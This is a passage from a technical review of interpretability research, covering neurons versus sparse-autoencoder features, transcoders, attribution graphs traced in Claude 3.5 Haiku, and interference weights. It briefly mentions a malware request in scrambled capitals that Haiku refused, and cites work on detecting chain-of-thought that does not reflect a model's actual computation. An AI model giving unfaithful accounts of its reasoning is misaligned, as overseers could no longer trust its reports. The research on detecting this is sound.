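This is strong evidence that single neurons can have an interpretable role. It doesn't show that most of them do, because the researchers picked the 23 by their descriptions and had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Some of the selected neurons also don't match their group exactly. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

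Circuit size is also still a problem. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, takes a stronger position. According to de Varda and colleagues, his *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers should study neurons and circuits directly because they are already interpretable. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, has a more selective view, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* summarizes as follows: MLP layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but the residual stream and attention need other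 tools.

### Sparse circuits and clear units

The 2023 and 2026 results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bricken and colleagues asked whether a unit has one meaning across all kinds of text, while Arora and colleagues asked how few units can account for one behaviour. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text could still belong to a sparse circuit for English subject–verb agreement, because English sentences would not trigger its response to Korean. Every neuron in such a circuit could therefore be polysemantic.

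The models also differ, in that the 2023 model had only 512 neurons, while Llama's MLP layers are much wider and gated. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a layer hold more features without becoming less sparse. If so, neurons in current models may be easier to interpret than those in the 2023 model.

Studies that measure the clarity of individual units mostly find learned features clearer than neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 481 people on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants tried to recognize a common pattern in the images that activate a unit most strongly, and then identify it in new images. They did this more reliably with dictionary features than with neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet50 seemed clearer than VGG16 only when the units were dictionary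 features.

Human judgments on this scale are valuable, but the experiments used only the strongest activations, where many polysemantic neurons look most interpretable, so they may have understated the advantage of features. But the experiments studied image models, so the result may not carry over to the gated layers of a language model.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently each unit in Gemma-2-2B responds to different categories of text. Their score is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution in every category and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 categories, the average was 0.405 for the base model, 0.621 for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. But the larger SAE scored lower than the smaller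 one on SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, where the averages were 0.183 for the base model, 0.386 for the smaller SAE and 0.219 for the larger.

These numbers provide little evidence about MLP neurons, because Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of the model's hidden state. Arora and colleagues criticize this kind of weak comparison. The score also favours sparse units, since it gives a perfect 1 to any unit whose activations all fall in one category, even if the unit activates on only a single text.

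In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues compare features with MLP neurons and report that features are easier to interpret and have more influence on the factual knowledge a model expresses.

Features can also be groups of neurons, a unit between the single neuron and the SAE feature. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva find these groups by factorizing MLP activations directly instead of training an SAE. They argue that SAEs often do badly in causal tests and learn their directions without regard to how the model computes.

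*DUNE* (2026) splits a unit into several subunits by dividing up its incoming weights. If the weights w equal w₁ + w₂, then w · h = w₁ · h + w₂ · h for any input h, so the subunits always add up exactly to the original unit. In language models, *DUNE* splits the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, each of which is a linear function of its inputs. The architecture does not privilege any basis for this output, so what gets split is partly arbitrary.

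### What would decide between them

A fair comparison of neurons and features would train the autoencoder on the same hidden activations the neurons come from, and use both to explain the same behaviours. It would also count the autoencoder's error against the features, because a circuit that is small only when a large error is left unexplained does not explain much.

It would also have to measure effects on other behaviours. If a neuron in the circuit for subject–verb agreement also responds to Korean text, suppressing it should make the model worse at Korean, whereas suppressing a monosemantic feature with the same effect on agreement should not. Fereidouni and colleagues ran a similar test, trying to remove one category of text from a model's internal representation while leaving the others intact. SAE features allowed more precise removal than the base model's coordinates when they suppressed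 only part of each unit's activation. Repeating this test with MLP neurons in place of those coordinates would show more directly whether polysemanticity does any practical harm.

The features would then have to lead to the same account of what the model does with a new random seed and a different dictionary size, even if the individual features changed. Otherwise, neurons would be the better choice, even if each one were harder to describe, because a different dictionary could always lead to a different explanation of the same model.

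## Tracing features through the weights on a single prompt

To explain how a model gets from one feature to the next on a given prompt, we need both the list of active features and the model's weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines them in an attribution graph. Most of the graph's nodes are features active on that prompt, and the researchers calculate its edges from the weights. Before they could do this, they had to find a way to handle the MLP layers.

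### Getting past the non-linearity

Once we freeze the attention patterns of an attention-only model, we can split it into separate paths, because only additions and matrix multiplications remain. MLP layers prevent this because their neurons are nonlinear. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2. The neuron outputs 1, but the features would produce 3 and 0 on their own, so we can't split the output into one effect per feature. We could fix which neurons are on for a given prompt, but every path would then pass through thousands of neurons, many of them polysemantic.

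A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the whole layer. It has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the vector it receives, it learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, credit the idea to two groups, Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues, who both published it in 2024. The simplest version minimizes

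‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ Σ_i a_i

where ŷ is the predicted output and a_i is the activation of feature i.

Each feature still has a non-linearity, which determines how active it is. But an active feature adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the residual stream, and later features read the stream with a dot product. So the non-linearities are now inside the nodes of the graph, and the connections between nodes are linear.

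### Building the substitute model

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and predicted outputs are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimizes the squared errors of all the layers plus a sparsity penalty, λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i), where d_i joins all of feature i's output directions into one vector and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one, which should reduce the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Including ‖d_i‖ serves the same purpose as fixing the length of each direction in a sparse autoencoder.

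The researchers trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

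Cross-layer features shorten the paths in the graphs. The norm of the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to stop new information from drowning it out. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. But the graph made with separate transcoders had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

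Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction and call the result the replacement model. Its top prediction matched the original 18-layer model's on 50% of test prompts, which is too few for it to stand in for the original. The researchers tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.

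They therefore correct the substitute model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and the numbers its normalization layers divide by, and hold both fixed in the substitute. At every layer and position, they also add back the difference between the true MLP output and the substitute's prediction. This "local replacement model" reproduces every activation and logit exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

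### Calculating an edge

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the virtual weight between them. To get the virtual weight, we follow every route from the source's output directions to the target's encoder, through the stream and the frozen attention heads, and add up the results.

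As a made-up example, take a stream with two coordinates and a source feature in layer 1 with an activation of 3. For each unit of activation, it writes (1, 0) to the stream in layer 1 and (1, 1) in layer 2, or (2, 1) in total. The target is a layer-3 feature at a later position, with encoder weights (2, −1). The only route between the positions is a head in layer 3 that attends to the source's position with weight one half and whose OV matrix turns (a, b) into (2a, 0). The head turns (2, 1) into (4, 0), the target reads this as 8, and the attention weight halves it. The virtual weight is therefore 4, and the edge is 3 × 4 = 12. (For simplicity, this ignores normalization, which would divide the result by a fixed number.)

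The edges into a feature add up to its value before JumpReLU. If the target also receives −4 from another feature and 1 from an error node, its value is 12 − 4 + 1 = 9. Without the source feature, the target's value would be −3 and it would be inactive. Rotating the stream would change the output directions, the OV matrix and the encoder weights, but the edge would still be 12.

If both features were at the same position with no head between them, the virtual weight would be (2, 1) · (2, −1) = 3 on every prompt. Routes through heads depend on where the heads attend, so they change with the prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, cites this as the reason its graphs remain specific to one prompt.

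Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the values so that each node's incoming edges sum to one. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. For example, if a feature supplies 40% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the output token, that path adds 0.2 to the first feature's influence. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Because the method ignores signs, two large contributions that cancel both count as influential.

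The result can still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence of both.

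In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labeled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. Both paths lead to a "say Austin" group. Direct positive edges also connect Dallas features to Austin features, bypassing Texas.

The group labels leave out a lot. For example, one of the Texas features responds to texts about law and government in the state, but only its connection with Texas matters here.

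Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups of features in advance, then tested them in the original model by setting a group's activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

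They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a similar graph leading through California to Sacramento. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The change in the model's answer is stronger evidence than the weakening of the Texas features. During an intervention, the researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so a feature that reads the stream before that point has to respond as its direct edges predict. The weakening of the Texas features could therefore be partly automatic. The model's answer isn't fixed in this way, and "Sacramento" is a specific prediction that could easily have failed. Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the output as their most important evidence.

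Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so the interventions had to be stronger. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that zeroing can fail even when the features play the roles the graph predicts, because the experiments capture only part of those mechanisms.

### How closely the graph follows the model

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one can't be traced any further. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and 39% from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens. A more lenient score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, was 80% for the cross-layer transcoder and 78% for the separate ones. These figures are for a single prompt, and results can be much worse on others. When a user asked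 Haiku for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the features behind its refusal came from.

A graph with few errors could still describe the wrong mechanism, because two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, high enough for the graphs to be useful for generating hypotheses.

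Their broader test gave worse results. They perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared how each changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries rebuilt the activations more accurately but were slightly less faithful on this test, so we can't assume that better reconstruction will solve the problem.

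Ameisen and colleagues recognize that this seems to conflict with their successful case studies, but they point out that those interventions were much coarser. They usually changed several features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. I think this makes the results compatible, but it limits what the case studies can support. The Dallas experiments are good evidence that the model represents Texas on the way to Austin, but much weaker evidence for the size of any particular edge.

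Results from a vision model also raise doubts about the substitute. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports that the 2026 study's image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced its last few MLP layers, but worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. Cross-layer transcoders did about as well as separate transcoders for each layer, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found them clearly better in a language model. Adding error nodes would restore the classifier's outputs on any given image, but it would also move more of the computation into nodes that nobody can interpret.

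By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when an explanation depends on them. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why a "can't answer" feature is off. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

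It is also hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active in only some of the contexts, as we would expect from feature splitting.

Lindsey and colleagues subjectively estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from these successes, and even in those, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

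### Why a head looked where it did

The most serious gap comes from freezing the attention patterns. The graph includes what a head copies (its OV circuit) but not why it attends to one place over another (its QK circuit). For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the name. The earlier work on two-layer models could explain how an induction head finds the right token, so the newer method explains less in this respect.

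Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include this. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at both positions as a sum of features. If the features at the attending position have activations a_i, those at the other position have activations b_j, and u_i and u_j are their directions, the head's attention score is

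Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK u_j) + terms for biases and errors

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Elhage and colleagues used the same expansion for two-layer models, but with the outputs of earlier heads instead of features.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through heads between two layers grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They avoided this problem by placing features in the stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. However, these edges also cross an MLP layer, so they are no longer linear and may hold only for the particular prompt.

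On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found the two steps of an induction circuit, but with broader categories than in the small models. One set of heads moves information from "Aunt" to "Sally" because "first name" features match features for a title before a name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to suppress the features in 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensate when only a few stop attending.

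A head can also combine several matches. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", one match was between "Mary" and "the token after 'Mary'", and another was between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Each match contributed separately to the score.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the stated one, as they had expected. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' input was enough to change the answer to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Their QK matrices have mostly positive eigenvalues in the heads that detect a fit and mostly negative ones in the heads that detect a mismatch,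 so part of this explanation doesn't depend on the learned features.

The extension explains attention scores better than it explains where a head attends, since a head may attend to a token only because every other token scored lower. The calculation includes those other scores, but researchers still have to search through them by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the right option because of "correct answer" features on that option. They couldn't fully trace how the model had worked out which answer was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

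### The method in 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for models with public weights, and the website Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Training the transcoders still takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training 5 million cross-layer features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale.

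Other papers have adapted the method to new models and uses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take both images and text, with a separate transcoder for each layer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning to help detect when that reasoning doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer. The graphs are hard to rely on for this purpose because it is uncertain how faithfully they represent that computation themselves.

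Researchers have also made progress in automating the slow work of grouping and labeling features. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features by their connections in the graph, has one language model describe each cluster, and uses another to score the descriptions. Automatic labels need checking, since even people mislabel features in simple cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". Testing it on every pair of numbers below 100 showed that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

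*ADAG* takes its graph-building method from Arora and colleagues, who traced circuits through Llama's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, setting those below a threshold to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better. Arora and colleagues used a different scoring method and compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, so their results don't settle whether neurons can match cross-layer transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues describe cross-layer transcoders as a stepping stone and think they will quite likely replace the method with something significantly different.

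## Feature-to-feature weights that hold on every input

An attribution graph explains only one prompt, but the virtual weight between two features at the same position is the same on every prompt. In principle, we could calculate all of these weights once and read the model's circuits from them without running the model.

Many of the feature-to-feature weights may be meaningless. A model has more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the direction one feature writes along overlaps with the directions that many unrelated features read. Each overlap connects two features, because activity in the first changes the input to the other, but the connection serves no purpose. Researchers call these connections interference weights. They also use the term weight superposition, because squeezing features into too few dimensions also squeezes the connections between them.

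For example, in the pentagon from the toy networks, copying five features requires five connections, one from each feature to itself. But the product WᵀW, which holds the network's actual connections, has 25 non-zero entries: five of 1, ten of 0.31 and ten of −0.81. Someone who saw only this matrix might conclude that features 1 and 3 strongly suppress each other, although nothing in the task relates them.

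### How large chance overlaps get

Suppose the stream has 4,096 coordinates, and every feature reads and writes along a random direction of length one. The virtual weight between two unrelated features then averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. If a feature has 100,000 possible sources in an earlier layer, the largest of these chance weights will be about 0.07, and around 140 will exceed 0.05, so we couldn't identify a real connection of 0.05 by its size. Among the 10 billion pairs between two layers of 100,000 features each, the largest chance weight is about 0.1.

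The effects also add up, though they partly cancel. If 100 unrelated features are each active with a strength of one, their total contribution is typically √100/64, or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 would filter out nearly all of this noise. So a model can work well despite the interference, but a person reading its weights still has to deal with all 100,000 connections.

Real feature directions aren't random, though. Training can affect which pairs overlap and by how much, but it can't eliminate overlap, because 100,000 unit directions in 4,096 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0153, just below the value for random directions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) trained toy networks to convergence and found that the feature directions formed pentagons when each feature was active 25% of the time. When each feature was active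 only 0.1% of the time, the directions formed no regular shape, but the interference weights stayed within a limit that random directions would occasionally exceed.

Correlations between features also affect these weights. In another toy network, the features formed two sets of 100, and features from different sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because an overlap does no harm if the two features never occur together, so some of the largest weights in a model may be the least important. A large overlap isn't necessarily accidental, though, since related features can overlap for good reasons, as when a large dictionary splits one feature into several similar ones.

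### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues, who describe their work as an informal note with low confidence throughout, consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between each weight and the ideal weight the model would have without superposition. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

We can apply the second definition to the connection of −0.81 from feature 1 to feature 3 in the pentagon, with the bias of −0.31 from before. If only feature 1 is active, the connection has no effect, because ReLU sets the third output to zero anyway. If features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, the third output is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU turns into 0. Without the connection it would be 0.69, much closer to the correct value of 1. So as long as no more than two features are active,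 this connection either does nothing or makes the output worse.

The main toy network in the note had 100 features and 20 dimensions, and each feature was active 2% of the time. When the researchers trained two copies from different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The small logit effects of Bricken and colleagues' two Arabic features were also unrelated to each other.

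In this first network, size was almost enough to separate the real weights from the interference weights. Olah and colleagues therefore created a harder case by training a network to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The two kinds of weight then overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models. But this result depended on stopping training early, so it shows only that such an overlap is possible, not that we should expect it.

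In general, we can't recover the ideal weights by treating each observed weight as a sum of the real weights compressed into it. The note gives a counterexample. Suppose two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this for both features, whereas adding their separate weights would give 4.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

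Answering the same question in a trained transformer takes much more computation. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) made it feasible by using a small model. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a stream of 256 coordinates, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization, so its paths are exact products of matrices. The researchers trained it on English text and code, then replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's error as a separate term.

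The researchers then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, including the QK and OV connections of each head. This turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights, which they sorted using two measures.

A weight's *effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, it is

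½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. As a made-up example, compare two weights from the same source, with s = 1. The first has w = 2 but points to a token with a probability of 0.001, so its effectiveness is about 0.002. The second has w = 1 and points to a token with a probability of 0.2, so its effectiveness is 0.08. The smaller weight is 40 times as effective, because the larger one raises a token that other paths have already made very unlikely.

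A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in the loss when it is removed. For weights that point to a logit, this is the average of

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if j is the correct next token

and the same expression without the final sw if it isn't. In the example, removing the second weight raises the loss by 0.865 when its token is correct and lowers it by 0.135 when it isn't. The weight is helpful overall if its token is correct more than 13.5% of the time. The first weight can be helpful only if its token is sometimes correct, and if that never happens it is harmful.

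In a real case from the study, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting the final "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the predictions worse whenever it affects them, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top weights also pointed to plausible upper-case continuations.

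I find this more convincing than an example with learned features. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so the odd result can't be due to a badly trained transcoder.

### When the largest weights mislead

Large virtual weights are only sometimes misleading. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which connect it to Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, are among its most helpful. But another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, and its largest weights connect it to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remained near the top.

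A third feature, which responds to newlines in computer code, is harder to understand from its weights. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights, although the feature sometimes responds weakly to them. The position weights are misleading because positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount.

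Attention brings in information about nearby code, which activates the feature. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this information, but the negative weights keep most of the other whitespace tokens below the threshold. The most effective weights included these negative ones, which a list of the largest positive weights would have omitted.

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights and found the same pattern across all the kinds of connection. The most effective weights were almost all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed.

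### How many weights are left

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them should leave a model simple enough to read. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more.

But 30% of 331 million is still about 99 million weights, and the original model had only 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, roughly the original model's parameter count, the predictions became much worse.

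A better ranking might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. That alone is weak evidence, since tiny effects with random signs would also be positive about half the time, but tens of percent of the weights were still clearly above zero. The benefit is much more concentrated, with about 2.4% of the sampled weights accounting for 90% of the total helpfulness and 13.6% accounting for 99%. If the same held for the whole model, reaching 90% would require about 8 million weights.

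In the sample, the total effect of the helpful weights was about 13 times that of the harmful ones, so interference seems to hinder people reading the model more than it hurts the model's performance. These totals come from removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could have quite different effects.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from using tokens and features as endpoints. If the model treats many tokens alike because they belong to the same language or part of speech, a single rule about a group of tokens appears as thousands of separate weights. They also admit that some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic and that their measures would take too much computation to apply to most connections in a large model.

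Ameisen and colleagues had already used a measure that takes less computation, averaging each connection's effect over a dataset. One version gives more weight to cases where the target feature is strongly active. They found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that such averages can differ greatly from the original weights and depend on the choice of dataset. The objection also applies to effectiveness and helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the same on every input, but whether it counts as harmful depends on the text in this particular training set.

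Discarding interference weights altogether is also risky. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference when studying alignment, meaning whether a model's goals match what people intend, but they aren't fully convinced.

### Reading sparse autoencoder features without any text

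Some researchers have gone ahead and read features from the weights of larger models. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied the residual-stream features of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made four comparisons for each feature:

- its encoder direction with the token embeddings, to see which tokens should activate it
- its decoder direction with the unembedding, to see which tokens it makes more likely
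- its decoder direction with each query matrix in the next layer, to see how it changes what a position attends to
- its decoder direction with each key matrix there, to see how it changes the attention a position receives

They called a feature semantic if its highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens scored much higher than the rest. To find features that matter for attention, they simulated how each feature would distribute its attention over all the others in the dictionary. A query specialist gives over 95% of its simulated attention in some head to ten features. A key hub receives, on average, over 25% of the simulated attention of the ten features that attend to it most. The table shows the average share of features per layer that met each standard.

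| Model | Semantic by output tokens | Semantic by input tokens | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% | 39.54% | 2.90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% | 53.82% | 6.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% | 9.75% | 0.85% |

The percentages depend heavily on the threshold chosen. For Gemma-2-9B, the share of features that were semantic by output tokens ranged from 10% to 50% across thresholds. The share's trend with depth is more reliable, since it stayed nearly the same across these thresholds.

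In both Gemma models, semantic features were common in the first and last layers and rarer in between. In Llama, features that recognize input tokens were common early and almost disappeared after the first third of the model. Features that predict output tokens became more common with depth, reaching over 50% in the last layer.

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the embeddings, because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama uses separate ones. This is plausible, since an early Gemma feature that detects "ice" and writes along nearly the same direction will also appear to predict "ice", even if it only registers the current token. In Llama, detecting a token and predicting it look different. But the comparison can't isolate the cause, because Llama was the only model with separate matrices, and its autoencoders also came from a different project and had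 less similar encoder and decoder directions.

The attention measurements also reflected the architecture. The number of specialists rose and fell every two layers in Gemma, whose layers alternate between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate, and its number of specialists showed no such pattern.

To check that these features affect the model, Liu and Deng removed them one at a time on prompts that activated them strongly. Removing a semantic feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic feature at the same position changed that logit by 0.02 to 0.13. Removing query specialists or key hubs likewise changed attention far more than removing the features they were paired with.

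The comparison makes the effect look stronger than it is. The two features in each pair had decoder directions of similar length, but the researchers didn't match their activation levels. The feature under test was at its peak, while its partner only had to be active. They also measured both effects on a token chosen using the semantic feature's weights. The experiments do show that later layers don't cancel the predicted effects.

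Some query specialists in the attention results could also be artifacts of interference, because the simulated competition includes all 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B's dictionary at once, and many pairs of them may never occur together in a text. Removing a specialist changed the attention pattern, but the researchers didn't test whether the change involved the ten features that the weights had predicted.

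### Weight-based and prompt-based graphs

Golimblevskaia and colleagues add a check for individual connections. Their method, WeightLens, describes each transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it. It collects tokens whose embeddings have an unusually large product with the feature's encoder direction, then adds the tokens that describe strongly connected features in earlier layers. The model then processes each candidate token alone, and WeightLens keeps only those that activate the feature. This removes many false connections, such as one from a feature related to questions and FAQs that was among the strongest inputs to a feature for plant-dwelling insects.

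The check produced a description for only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the rest probably depend on context, which a single token can't provide.

The researchers compared the WeightLens descriptions of Gemma features in ten layers with two sets of descriptions made from the texts that activate each feature. The WeightLens descriptions were accurate but incomplete. In all ten layers, a language model given the WeightLens description was better at writing new text that activated the feature, but the feature was also more likely to respond to things the description left out.

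All the methods did badly at predicting how changing a feature's activation affects the output, with average scores of 0.15 or less out of 1. According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, changing a single transcoder feature rarely has much effect. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

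Golimblevskaia and colleagues also compared a graph made only from weights with an attribution graph for the same feature, which is in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and responds to forms of the word "all". The prompt for the attribution graph was "The team completed all". Both graphs showed strong inputs from a feature in layer 16 and from another "all" feature in layer 18, as well as a connection from layer 0 to the layer-18 feature. The attribution graph also had edges that depended on the earlier words of the prompt, which can't be found from the weights alone.

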